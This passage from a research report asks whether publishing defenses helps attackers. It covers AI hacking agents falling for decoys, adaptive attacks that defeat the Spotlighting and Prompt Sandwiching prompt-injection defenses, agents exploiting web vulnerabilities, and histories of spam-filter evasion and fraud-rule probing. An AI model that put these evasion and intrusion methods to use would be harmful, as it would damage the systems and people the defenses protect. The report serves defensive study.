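Those figures come from about ten runs per model, and Tracebit excluded runs in which a model refused the task, but the drop is still very large. The agents found what looked like inside knowledge of the defense, and following it made them fail. An operator who lets an agent read about defenses during an attack therefore has to worry about who wrote the text, especially if the agent found it on the target's own systems.

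### Recognizing a trap and taking the bait anyway

An agent may attack a trap even when it correctly recognizes it as one. For *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) gave 21 models a questionnaire that researchers had designed for human attackers. Its 174 items, such as file listings and web server logs, mixed real weaknesses, planted traps and harmless lines. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they thought were traps.

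The models attacked traps in 78.5 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent for the 47 people who had taken the original test. When a model's written reasoning identified something as a trap, the model still marked it for attack 73 percent of the time and avoided it only 20 percent of the time.

Across the 21 models, how often a model noticed traps was almost unrelated to how often it attacked them (rank correlation 0.08). Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98 percent of its reasoning and attacked 73 percent of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick noticed traps in only 10 percent and attacked 68 percent.

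As hrbrmstr points out, the test has an important limit. Each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. There was no penalty for marking a line, and marking a trap set off no alarm, so a model could reasonably treat the exercise as a request to list everything that might be worth investigating. An agent in a real attack can lose its access if it touches the wrong file, so it might behave differently even if it recognizes the same traps.

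This may also explain why the questionnaire seems to conflict with Tracebit's results. The questionnaire asked all the models to mark traps, which revealed that traps might be present, but they attacked the traps anyway. Tracebit's agents had to act over many steps, so caution could stop them from reaching a target. Prinos and colleagues call for further work on the conflict, which could equally come from differences in the prompts or the decoys.

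The same gap appears in live attacks, but it is weaker. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) placed decoys and fake secrets in vulnerable web applications. Their system moved any visitor it identified as an attacker to an isolated copy of the application. One attacker was ARTEX, an open-source program that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions within weeks of its release in July 2026.

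ARTEX's instructions told it to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts and to verify them, but it still reported a fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs with decoys. In ten runs it called some item a decoy or trap in its final report, and in five of those reports it also presented another planted secret as real. Noticing one trap did not reliably make the agent suspicious of other evidence, although the reports don't show which item it found first.

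Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at this. It never submitted a fake secret in 80 runs with decoys, although it had marked most of the traps on the questionnaire. Its instructions asked it to note any decoys it saw and gave examples of suspicious items, which may have helped. Roh and colleagues did not run it without this advice, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the advice.

The agent judged secrets well, but the defense still cut the number of applications it compromised from 26 of 40 to 5 of 40. The defense worked because it reacted to the agent's requests, and an agent may already have made the request that exposes it by the time it decides that something is a decoy.

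### From a published method to a working attack

Many published defenses are algorithms, and to beat one, an attacker has to turn a description into working code. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark that Carlini, Rando and colleagues introduced in March 2025, measures whether agents can do this. The agent receives the paper and code for a defense against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause an AI system to misclassify them. It then has to produce examples that defeat the defense.

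The agent broke 75 percent of the simplified defenses, which were written like homework exercises, but only 13 percent of those taken from real research code. With a stronger model, its success rate rose to 21 percent on the research defenses and fell to 54 percent on the exercises. Understanding the textbook version of a defense was evidently not enough to cope with the untidy code that researchers publish.

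These scores are old by the standards of AI agents and are probably a poor guide to what current models can do. The design is still informative because it separates having a description of a defense from being able to use that description. It can't measure how much the description helps, since every agent received the paper and the code.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well twelve published defenses for language models hold up when the attacker adjusts to them. Some of the defenses aim to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful material. Others aim to stop prompt injection, in which text from elsewhere, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model follows. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, typically after testing the defense against a fixed collection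 of old attacks or a generic automated method.

In the adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposed text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and changed the most promising versions. In one method a language model suggested the changes, and in another the researchers also trained the model that wrote the attacks. More than 500 people took part in a separate competition. Most of the twelve defenses failed more than 90 percent of the time against the attack the researchers chose for each.

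Two defenses against prompt injection show how much a static test can mislead. Spotlighting puts special marks around trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model is less likely to lose track of the request. A benchmark's fixed attacks had a success rate as low as 1 percent, but the automated search used by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

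The adaptive attackers also had far more computing power and far more attempts, so that whole increase should not be credited to knowledge of the defense. Nasr and colleagues assumed, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, and they deliberately did not measure how hard each defense was to break.

For defenses that add instructions to the prompt, the researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded with the defense and without it. This suggests that the details of these defenses mattered little. An attacker who had never read about Prompt Sandwiching could probably have found the same attacks by trial and error. If so, keeping such a defense secret would add little protection, while limiting the number of attempts might add a good deal.

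### Working with and without a vulnerability notice

Software makers and security researchers publish notices about vulnerabilities so that owners know what to repair. Attackers can use the same notices to learn where to look. In 2024, Fang and colleagues measured how much this helps an agent, using 15 known vulnerabilities. An agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87 percent) when it had the public description and 1 (7 percent) when it did not.

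Agents in 2026 can compromise many web applications without being told what kind of flaw to look for. In Roh and colleagues' experiments without decoys, the attackers received an application's address and a list of eight kinds of damage that would count as success. They were not told which application it was, what kind of flaw it had or any passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised 26 of 40 applications. ARTEX, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compromised 20 of the same 40 with a limit of 20 minutes for each. It also compromised 15 of 20 applications in a new set that the researchers had built.

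Roh and colleagues did not repeat the attacks with descriptions, so how much a description helps current agents remains unknown. Opus 4.8 failed on 14 of the 40 applications in their test, so a description could have raised its success rate by at most 35 percentage points, compared with the 80-point gain that Fang and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different vulnerabilities, but the difference is too large to ignore.

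An agent that isn't given a vulnerability notice may still know about the flaw from training, since the vulnerabilities in both sets became public between 2017 and 2024. If it recognizes the application and recalls the flaw, it is still using published knowledge. ARTEX also kept a shared memory between tasks and sometimes retrieved notes from earlier ones. An attack counted even if it used a flaw other than the listed one, which gave the agents more ways to succeed.

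Testing agents on unpublished flaws would show whether they find flaws themselves or recall them from training. Without that evidence, the safest reading is that agents now need less help in the prompt, partly because they are better at finding flaws and partly because their models' training data may include the old ones.

### What a stronger model still gains from reading

General knowledge of a defense seems to lose its value first, because the more a model has learned about a subject, the less it gains from a guide to it. In Cordeiro and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 4 identified all 48 SSH decoys without any notes, so the notes could not improve its score. The same model missed all 288 industrial decoys until it had help. Cordeiro and colleagues attribute such differences to training data, which contains far more about common services than about industrial ones.

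The three models tested were also much smaller than the strongest ones available. A leading model would probably identify more than 19 percent of the same decoys without the notes, so the notes would make less difference. The questionnaire results support this, since Opus 4.8 noticed traps almost everywhere, though a suspicious file name is easier to spot than a flaw in a simulated industrial protocol.

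Stronger models may also be getting somewhat better at acting on what they notice. Prinos and colleagues emphasize that capability did not protect models from traps, which is a fair summary of all 21 models, but later versions did better within two families. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked 92 percent of the traps, Opus 4.7 attacked 77 percent and Opus 4.8 attacked 73 percent. GPT-5.4 attacked 82 percent and GPT-5.5 attacked 72 percent. All of these models still attacked traps far more often than people did, and five models are too few to establish a trend.

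Tracebit also reports that more capable models are harder to deceive. When the company combined nine kinds of deception, the four models that the fake report had easily misled reached no objective in 40 runs, while OpenAI's Astra reached an objective in 8 of its 10 runs. Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data soon, which would give future agents some of this knowledge without anyone adding it to a scaffold.

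For a model like Astra, reading about a defense may mainly save time. The combined deceptions increased its average running time from 9 minutes to 81 and the average cost of running the model from $5.55 to $21.77. It usually succeeded anyway, so a guide to the traps could not have raised its success rate much. But a guide might have saved most of the extra 72 minutes, which would have left the defender much less time to respond.

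Facts about a particular site are different, because a model can't always work them out, however intelligent it is. The operator in the gardening forum example knew which thread was the decoy because the forum had announced it. If that thread looked exactly like the others, a stronger model would be no better than a weaker one at picking it out by looking, and would gain just as much from the announcement.

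## What happened to spam filters whose workings were public?

Public spam filters kept working as long as people kept updating them. The programmer Paul Graham published a simple statistical method for filtering spam in 2002, and spammers soon learned to pad their messages with innocent words. In an experiment on mail from 2004, padding got nearly all the blocked spam past one such filter, and retraining restored the filter almost completely. Filters made of fixed public rules soon became less effective, and usually worked best on spam from the year before their release.

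The record on spam filters covers millions of messages over more than a decade, but there are only a few documented cases of AI agents adapting to a published defense, all of them recent.

### How a statistical filter weighs words

Early filters looked for features that a programmer had picked by hand. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, reported that searching for the word "click" caught 79.7 percent of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of his legitimate mail. He spent about six months writing such filters and found that the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch and that stricter filters wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

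So he wrote a program that found the clues in the mail itself. It counted how often each word occurred in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones, and used the counts to calculate the odds that a message containing that word was spam. To judge a new message, it multiplied together the odds for the message's words.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. Now suppose the message contains three words that are each ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Each word multiplies the odds by 10, so they rise to 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1. Graham's program treated a message as spam if the probability was above 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, so it would block this one.

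The sender now adds words that are three times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, so each one divides the odds by three. The odds fall to 333 to 1, then 111, 37, 12 and, with the fifth word, about 4 to 1. The message gets through, although it still contains all three words that made it look like spam.

Padding spam with innocent words works because the filter treats each word as separate evidence, which is the "naive" assumption in the statistical method called naive Bayes. Graham limited the damage by using only the fifteen words in a message whose spam probabilities were furthest from 50%. A spammer therefore needed strongly innocent words, since a long list of mildly innocent ones would not help much.

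Graham thought anyone who proposes a filter should be able to say how well it would perform against spammers who knew exactly how it worked. His answer was to publish the method but keep the word counts private, with each user's filter learning from that user's mail. He often got mail about the programming language Lisp and never got spam that mentioned it, so for him the word was "a kind of password." One spam message got through because it happened to contain the names of several programming languages and of a friend of his. Most other people's filters would probably have caught it, since they would have treated those words as neutral.

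This resembles Kerckhoffs's principle, with the private word counts as the key. They are a weaker key than a cryptographic one because a spammer can guess many of the words people use in ordinary mail.

Publication also helped the filters spread. In an interview with Haskins, Graham said that the idea was not new, but earlier filters of this type had worked so badly that people thought filtering was hopeless. His algorithm was simple enough that doubters could try it themselves.

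Cormack and Lynam later tested eleven variants of six widely used open-source filters in *On-line Supervised Spam Filter Evaluation*. They fed each filter, in order, the 49,086 messages that one person had received between August 2003 and March 2004, correcting its mistakes along the way. They concluded that content-based filters could remove 98 percent of spam while losing 0.1 percent of legitimate mail. Spammers could read the filters' code too, and Graham's essay had been public for a year when the first of these messages arrived. However, few spammers would have bothered to study one person's mailbox.

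### How many innocent words does a spammer need?

Most users label too few messages to train a personal spam filter, so a large email provider also needs a filter that many users share. A shared filter is a much more attractive target for spammers. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek built two shared filters from 500,000 messages that users of Microsoft's Hotmail service had labeled. One used naive Bayes. The other used maximum entropy, which adjusts the weights of all the words together to best separate spam from legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter missed 31 percent fewer spam messages than the naive Bayes filter when both had a false positive rate of 10 percent. Lowd and Meek attribute part of that high rate to mistakes in the users' labels.

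They then calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through:

| What the spammer has to go on | Added words, naive Bayes | Test messages | Added words, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public texts and old spam | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| The filter's verdicts, with a quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| The filter's verdicts, with a thorough search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

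The spammer in the top row never interacts with the filter. He compares ordinary English, such as news articles, with a collection of spam and picks words that are much more common in the ordinary English. Adding random dictionary words instead made his messages more likely to be caught, because so many spammers had already padded their messages this way that random words had become a sign of spam.

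The other two spammers have accounts that the filter protects, so they can send themselves test messages and see which ones arrive. This probing cut the number of words needed for the maximum entropy filter from 149 to 9. All three spammers know that the filter weighs words, which is the part Graham published. The two with accounts also learn about the particular weights by probing.

The maximum entropy filter was the more accurate one, but it was also easier to beat by probing. It gave some words very large weights, which helped it sort ordinary mail but also gave a spammer more powerful words to find. A static test would have favored this filter and missed the weakness.

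Lowd and Meek point out that the number of test messages worth sending depends on how many inboxes a spammer wants to reach. Sending 100,000 is worthwhile to reach 10 million inboxes, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Lowd and Meek also considered having the filter deliberately give some wrong answers. A spammer could get around that by repeating each test and averaging the results, while legitimate users would still face the extra mistakes.

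### What retraining restored, and what it cost

The only effective response Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter often. In their test, the simulated spammer padded each message with up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. With words from the thorough search, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87 percent less spam than before and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9 percent less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages that included padded spam, and gave those messages more weight. Afterward, both filters blocked as much padded spam as they had blocked ordinary spam before the attack, to within about 1.5 percent.

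The padding in the final test came from the same word list as the padding in the retraining messages. The result therefore shows that a filter can recover from a trick it has seen, but not how it would do against a spammer who switches to a new list. Lowd and Meek say they assume, "and hope", that retraining is faster than the search for new words.

Retraining a filter on spam padded with common words can also make it block more legitimate mail, because it begins to count those words as signs of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), a review of attempts to corrupt filters in this way, describes two tests in which common words reduced the share of blocked messages that were spam. The share fell from 84 to 67 percent in one test, meaning that about a third of the blocked messages were legitimate, and from 94 to 84 percent in the other.

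The researchers who ran those tests proposed that filters ignore common words and count a word as stronger evidence of legitimate mail if an outsider would be unlikely to guess that the recipient uses it. This is the same idea as Graham's password, and it works best when a filter can learn from plenty of one person's mail.

### Public rules, release by release

SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, combines several methods, including a statistical filter, lists of bad senders, and hundreds of handwritten rules that each look for one trick or telltale feature. Every rule that matches adds its score to a total, and a message usually counts as spam above 5 points. Anyone can download the rules, so a spammer can privately run a draft through the filter, see which rules it triggers, and revise it until the score is low enough.

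In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) tested how well the rules lasted by running the rule set from each of six releases, dated from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less and less spam after that release came out. The January 2007 set was the best match of the six for more than 65 percent of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30 percent of the spam from 2007.

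The developers replaced rules at a similar pace. Of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release, 347 were gone from the July 2003 release.

Guerra and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that spammers notice when filters catch their tricks and then use those tricks less. This is plausible, but part of the decline would have happened anyway. The developers wrote their rules from spam they had already seen, so a new release fitted the previous year's spam best, and spam also changes when products and mailing software change. In one case that Guerra and colleagues discuss, spammers began at the end of 2003 to give up certain ways of disguising text with HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. SpamAssassin's rules against these disguises first appeared in the June 2004 release, so that release can't have started the decline, although spammers may have been reacting to other filters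 or to rules still in development.

Even where spammers did react, the data can't show whether they had read the rules or just noticed that their messages had stopped arriving.

Many spam techniques persisted despite the rules against them. In a study published in 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb tracked spam construction techniques over three years, using SpamAssassin's tests to recognize each one. Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends* reports that, of 495 tests, 236 tracked techniques that died out or nearly did, 64 tracked techniques that persisted, and 195 showed a mixed or erratic pattern. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study with 169,274 messages of their own and again found that about half had died out. They classed 31 percent as persisting, against Pu and Webb's 13 percent, but the two figures are hard to compare because Pu and Webb had not published their exact definitions.

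A technique can survive a rule against it because one match adds only part of the score that a filter needs to block a message. Techniques also survive because spammers differ. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some were using old mailing software or did not know about better tricks. In 2010, the newest rules were the best match for only about 60 percent of spam, and older sets did better on the rest. About 41 percent of messages in the collection were in a group that almost any release could easily catch. The 2002 rules alone identified 57 percent of that group, and the 2009 rules 97 percent.

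Old public rules still caught some spam from people who never adapted to them. Removing a rule could also bring back the trick it caught. Spam that best fitted the 2007 rules became more common again in 2010, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that spammers had noticed that the newer release was worse at catching it. They suggest running old and new filters together.

These figures describe only SpamAssassin's fixed rules about content. Guerra and colleagues switched off the checks that depend on outside information, such as lists of bad senders, because they could not reconstruct what those lists contained in earlier years. A complete and current installation would have lost effectiveness more slowly than the fixed rules alone.

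### Anticipating the spammer's cheapest change

Retraining repairs a filter only after some spam has gotten through. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to prepare for the spammer's next move instead. They treated filtering as a game in which every change to a message means more effort for the spammer, a longer message or a weaker sales pitch. A spammer who wants to limit these drawbacks adds just enough innocent words to get under the filter's threshold.

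A spammer who stops there leaves a pattern that a filter can look for. The padded message in the earlier example had odds of about 4 to 1, and removing any one of the five added words raises the odds back to 12 to 1, which is over the threshold. For each message that looks innocent, the new filter works out which obvious spam messages a spammer could have turned into it with the least effort. It adds the probability of those originals to the evidence for spam and blocks the message if the total is high enough.

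Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each one, the ordinary filter missed all 481. The anticipating filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead of adding new ones, the anticipating filter missed 164 messages, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter.

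The simulated spammer knew every weight in the ordinary filter but did not know that the defender had replaced it. Lowd and Meek criticized this combination as unrealistic. It also means that the experiment did not test a published defense. A spammer who had read the paper could avoid the change that took the least effort, and the new filter's calculation would then no longer link the padded message to its original.

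The researchers also let the two sides take turns for many rounds, and the contest never settled. Words that the spammer used for padding became signs of spam, so he dropped them. The filter then stopped treating them as signs of spam, and he used them again. The filter's performance swung between two levels but always stayed well above that of an ordinary filter. Throughout these rounds, the spammer still treated his opponent as an ordinary naive Bayes filter.

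### Why email stayed usable

Irwin and Friedman cite estimates that by the mid-2000s up to 80 percent of attempts to send email were spam, yet people kept using email. Providers had several defenses besides filtering messages by their wording, and most of these remained nearly as effective after spammers read about them.

Providers could learn from their users' reports. In Hotmail's "feedback loop," volunteers labeled some of the messages they received as spam or legitimate. Because a spammer sent much the same message to many people, a few early reports could protect everyone who had not yet received it. Providers had to respond quickly. Hotmail's engineers saw spammers adapt to some new techniques within a week of deployment, partly by sending test messages to their own accounts.

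Providers also judged the sender. A spammer can rewrite a message for free, but the message has to come from an internet address, and providers keep and share lists of addresses that have sent spam. Spammers responded by sending through other people's infected computers. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) reports that around 2010 a thousand of these cost roughly $200 in Western countries and $5 to $10 in Asia. Address lists raised the cost of spamming but didn't stop it. They also caused false positives when a legitimate sender took over an address with a bad history.

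Sender authentication gave providers something more stable to judge than an address. Three open standards now work together:

- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain such as example.com publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the domain's owner has published.
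- With DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance), the owner tells receivers what to do with mail that claims to come from the domain but passes neither of the other checks.

Anyone can read these specifications, but reading them does not help a spammer forge a signature without the key. A spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate it correctly, and many did so early on. Authentication proves which domain a message came from, but not that anyone wants the message. It helps filtering mainly by making it harder for others to misuse a domain's good reputation. The signatures that engineers are now standardizing for AI agents use the same idea.

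The remaining defense was to make spam less profitable. Graham had argued in 2002 that filters did not have to be perfect, because spam's returns were so thin that even a modest drop in responses might put some spammers out of business. He estimated that at most 15 people in a million responded to a spam message, compared with 3,000 in a million for a mailed catalog. Spammers could still make money at that rate because sending cost them almost nothing.

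Levchenko and colleagues looked for the easiest place to interrupt the spam business. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, followed them to shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and bought products from those shops. For 76 purchases, they could see which bank received the money. Only 13 banks received these payments, and three of them handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

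A spammer could replace a lost web domain for about a dollar and find another server almost at once. Getting a new account to accept card payments took days or weeks and required a bank willing to deal with a risky business. The researchers kept buying for another four months, during which many of the shops changed banks, but only one bank was new to the list.

Card networks and the owners of copied brands then began to act against these accounts. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programs over two years. A focused campaign severely damaged credit card sales of counterfeit software. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies still led some programs to close and others to take payment in riskier ways, while the surviving programs developed countermeasures.

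The sellers could read about the payment research as easily as the banks could, but knowing that their bank was a weak point did not get them another bank. However, pressure on payments only works against spam that sells something by card, not against messages that try to steal a password.

### From bulk mail to AI agents

The biggest difference between spam and agents is repetition. Spammers sent near-identical messages in bulk, so each user's report helped a provider recognize many other copies. An agent can write every post from scratch and approach each site differently, so one report is much less useful for catching the next attempt. Lowd and Meek foresaw part of this in 2005, when they described an advanced option for spammers, which was to hide a list of innocent words by having a language model turn it into sentences. Agents write with language models by default.

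Defenders against agents may also have fewer reports to learn from. People could see spam in their inboxes and mark it. If an agent browses a shop or copies a website while behaving like an ordinary visitor, usually nobody notices, so the owner has no labeled examples for retraining a detector. Forums and wikis can get more reports because readers see what agents post, as they did with TomWikiAssist.

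Judging senders by reputation, as spam filters do, carries over only partly to website visitors. A crawler can use far too many addresses for an administrator to judge one by one, as one did on the Haskell project's servers. A site can judge a visitor better by an identifier the visitor can't easily replace, such as an established account or a signed identity.

Graham's point about purpose applies more directly to agents. He called the message the spammer's weak spot, because a spammer could disguise everything else but still had to deliver a sales pitch. An agent that advertises a product on a forum eventually has to mention the product, and one that copies a website has to request its pages. The agent can vary its wording or route, but it can't skip that step, so a defense that detects the step should last longer than one that detects a style of writing.

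Agents will probably adapt unevenly, as spammers did, because many operators won't follow the latest research on defenses. Old defenses should keep catching agents whose operators don't update them, but this group may shrink faster than the equivalent group of spammers did. A spammer with old mailing software had to replace it himself, whereas an operator's scaffold may already include an add-on such as Humanizer.

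Defenders also benefit because attacks by AI agents cost more than spam did. Sending another email cost a spammer almost nothing, while an attack run with OpenAI's Astra model cost more than $5 on average in Tracebit's tests. Cheaper models and simpler tasks lower that figure, but an operator still pays for every attempt and can't profit from 15 successes in a million attempts unless each one is worth a great deal. Many operators also rent their models from a company that can close their accounts, as Google did with the people behind PROMPTFLUX. Operators who run an open model on their own computers avoid that risk.

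## Does secrecy protect fraud detection?

Secrecy protects fraud detection only for a while. It forces fraudsters to spend time and money learning rules they could otherwise read, but every refused payment reveals something about the rule behind it. Banks, social networks and tax offices have hidden most of their detection rules for decades, so their record is a useful contrast to that of the public spam filters.

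In *Statistical Fraud Detection*, Bolton and Hand (2002) gave the usual argument for secrecy, that a detailed public description would give criminals the information they need to evade detection. They also noted that secrecy has limits, because criminals can find out that a method is in use and then change their strategy.

### From payment to label

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a typical system for card payments, modeled on the one their industrial partner runs. It has five layers:

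1. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the balance, the spending limit and whether the card is still active.
2. Blocking rules refuse payments that are clearly suspicious. They have to be quick, so they use only the few facts that come with the request.
3. Once a payment has gone through, scoring rules compare it with the customer's earlier purchases. A rule might give a high score to a card that someone used on two continents within an hour.
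4. A statistical model, trained on past payments, estimates the probability that the payment is fraudulent.
5. Investigators take the payments with the highest scores and call the cardholders.

The investigators can check very few payments. One of the study's two data sets contains more than 54 million online payments from ten months, or roughly 180,000 a day. The researchers agreed with their partner to assume that investigators could check 100 cards a day.

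Most alerts are also false, even in a very accurate system, because fraud is rare. Bolton and Hand describe a detector that correctly identifies 99 percent of fraudulent payments and 99 percent of legitimate ones. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 payments it flags will be fraudulent.

After a call, the investigator labels the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and the bank uses the label to retrain the model, usually at the end of the day. The bank labels the other payments much later. Some customers dispute a strange purchase they notice on their statement. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, which may be about a month, the bank counts it as genuine.

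### Why late labels help a fraudster who changes method

Suppose that on March 1 a group of fraudsters switches to a kind of purchase that was not among the frauds in the model's training data. The model gives these purchases low scores, so investigators don't review them. The bank learns about them from customers' complaints, many of which arrive in late March or April. Until then, it retrains the model on fraud from previous months. It also labels any purchase that no customer disputes as genuine, which trains the model to keep giving the new kind of fraud low scores.

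The investigators' quick labels help with this problem but don't fully solve it, because they cover only payments that already looked suspicious. To test how much they help, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues joined data from pairs of non-consecutive months, so that the payments changed abruptly in the middle. They measured what share of the 100 cards checked each day were really fraudulent. After the change, this share fell by 12.5 percent for a model that learned only from delayed labels, and by 7.7 percent for a system that gave equal weight to that model and a second one trained only on the investigators' labels.

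Nobody can tell from this experiment whether those figures understate or overstate what a clever fraudster could gain. Customers also shop differently from month to month, and the test doesn't separate their changes from the criminals'. The delay in most of the experiments was a week, but some labels take a month.

A bank can avoid waiting for labels by looking for anything unusual, such as a sudden jump in a customer's spending. That can catch a new kind of fraud on its first day. But honest customers buy unusual things too, so this approach produces false alarms, and investigators who see too many may start ignoring alerts.

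Some offenses take much longer to label. Bolton and Hand note that it can take years to establish that a particular transfer was part of a money-laundering scheme. By then, the launderers may have stopped using the method.

### How a hidden rule leaks

Since 1970, US law has required banks to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The rule was public from the start, and launderers responded by splitting large sums into smaller deposits at different banks. Congress later made this illegal, and banks can look for it by adding up an account's deposits over a short period. Even so, Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that the authorities catch only incompetent launderers.

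Launderers could read that limit in the law. If a bank keeps a limit secret, a fraudster can still find it by making purchases and seeing which ones the bank refuses. Suppose the bank refuses every payment above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $1,024. The fraudster tries $512. If the payment goes through, the limit is between $512 and $1,024, so he tries $768. If the bank refuses that, the limit is between $512 and $768. Each answer halves the range that remains:

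1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten tries, the fraudster knows the limit to within $1. In this simple case, keeping the limit secret only delays him by ten purchases. A real system is harder to work out because it combines many conditions, and a limit may differ from one customer to the next. But a fraudster rarely needs to understand the whole system, because he can use any one kind of purchase that works. A small test purchase can at least show him whether a stolen card is still active.

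Fraudsters can also learn how detection works from insiders, without testing it themselves. Bolton and Hand report that money launderers often have contacts in banks who tell them about the detection methods in use, and that phone company employees sell information to criminals. Fraudsters can also share what they learn from tests. If ten people each make one test purchase and pool the results, the bank sees only one odd payment per customer.

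A defender can make probing more expensive in several ways:

- Block the card after a refusal. A fraudster with one stolen card then can't use halving, because the first refusal ends his search. He has to work upward a dollar at a time, which could take 1,023 tries. This protection weakens quickly if he has more cards. With two, he needs at most 45 tries, and with ten he is back to ten.
- Delay the answer. Each test amount depends on the previous answer, so ten tries take ten weeks if every answer takes a week, and the bank can change the limit in the meantime. A fraudster with many cards can save time by testing many amounts at once, but that uses up cards and is easier to notice.
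- Say nothing. In the five-layer system, only the terminal and the blocking rules respond immediately. The scoring rules and the model do their work after the payment has gone through. A fraudster learns of them only when the bank blocks the card, and he may not know which purchase was responsible.
- Add randomness. If one answer in ten is wrong, all ten of his answers will be right only about 35 percent of the time. He can repeat each test five times and go with the majority, which raises his chance to about 92 percent but takes 50 tries.

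Each of these measures also affects honest customers. Customers don't want to wait a week to learn whether a payment went through, and a bank can't refuse one genuine purchase in ten to confuse criminals. It could limit its deliberate errors to payments near the threshold, where it is least sure whether a payment is fraudulent.

An AI agent could run this kind of search without supervision, which would save the fraudster labor, but it would still need the same number of answers. Measures that make each answer slow or expensive should therefore work against agents too. A website that blocks agents can use some of these measures.

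### Hiding the response at Facebook

Social networks can stay silent more easily than banks, because a message can fail to arrive without the sender noticing. Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described how Facebook was using this in 2011, when its system was making 25 billion checks a day. They divide the contest with an attacker into four phases:

- Attack: the attacker is active and Facebook has not noticed.
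- Detect: Facebook has noticed and is preparing its response.
- Defense: the response is working and the attacker has not noticed.
- Mutate: the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

Then the cycle starts again. Facebook tried to shorten the Attack and Detect phases and lengthen Defense and Mutate. Defense and Mutate together are much like the adaptation lag of a published defense, except that they begin when the defender starts using the method, not when someone publishes it.

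Facebook hid its countermeasures from attackers to lengthen the Defense phase. When it suspected an account of phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords), it hid the phishing messages from the intended victims but left them visible to the account's user. A phisher who checked his own account would think the attack was working. Cloudflare's labyrinth of decoy pages later used the same idea.

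Facebook could hide the block only temporarily. The attacker can discover it by sending a message to a second account he controls, and even without this test, he will eventually notice that he is getting no passwords and losing income.

To make attackers take longer to adapt, Facebook favored traits that were expensive to change. Its early filters caught phishing messages by their predictable subject lines, so phishers added punctuation, HTML tags and images. Facebook then used other evidence, including users' spam reports and the messages' IP addresses. As with email spam, new addresses cost more than new wording, even if the phishers knew what evidence Facebook was using.

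Speed was at least as important as concealment. In one phishing attack that Stein and colleagues charted hour by hour, the attacker used each stolen account to steal more, and Facebook detected it in the eighth hour. They argue that a rough response today is better than an accurate one tomorrow, even with twice the false-positive rate, because the attack may have reached a hundred times as many users by then.

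Facebook published this strategy but kept its working rules secret. Stein and colleagues explain why hiding a response should gain time, but they don't compare attacks in which Facebook hid its response with attacks in which it didn't. Their account is good evidence of how a large company thought about secrecy, but much weaker evidence of how much time secrecy gained.

### A tax formula protected by law

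US law protects the secrecy of the method that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, uses to score tax returns. The IRS gives each individual return a DIF ("discriminant function") score, and a higher score means that an audit is more likely to change the tax owed by a significant amount. Experienced examiners screen the returns, starting with the highest scores, and decide which to audit.

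IRS lawyers wrote in an internal message (IRS, 2019) that the agency would withhold a DIF score even in a lawsuit. They cited a federal statute under which no law requires the IRS to disclose "standards used or to be used for the selection of returns for examination." But a 1998 law described by the Government Accountability Office does require the IRS to give taxpayers a general explanation of how it chooses returns.

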